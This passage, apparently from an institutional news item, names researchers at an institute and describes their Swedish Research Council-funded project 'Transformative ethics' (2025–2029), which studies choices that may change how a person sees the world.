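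Asker, Campbell and Mosquera are not on PRESCIENT's list. Campbell and Mosquera joined Stefánsson in another project at the Institute, Transformative ethics, which has 12 million kronor in funding from the Swedish Research Council for 2025–2029. The project is about how someone can choose well when the choice itself may change how they see the world, such as the choice to use a device that would give them a new sense.
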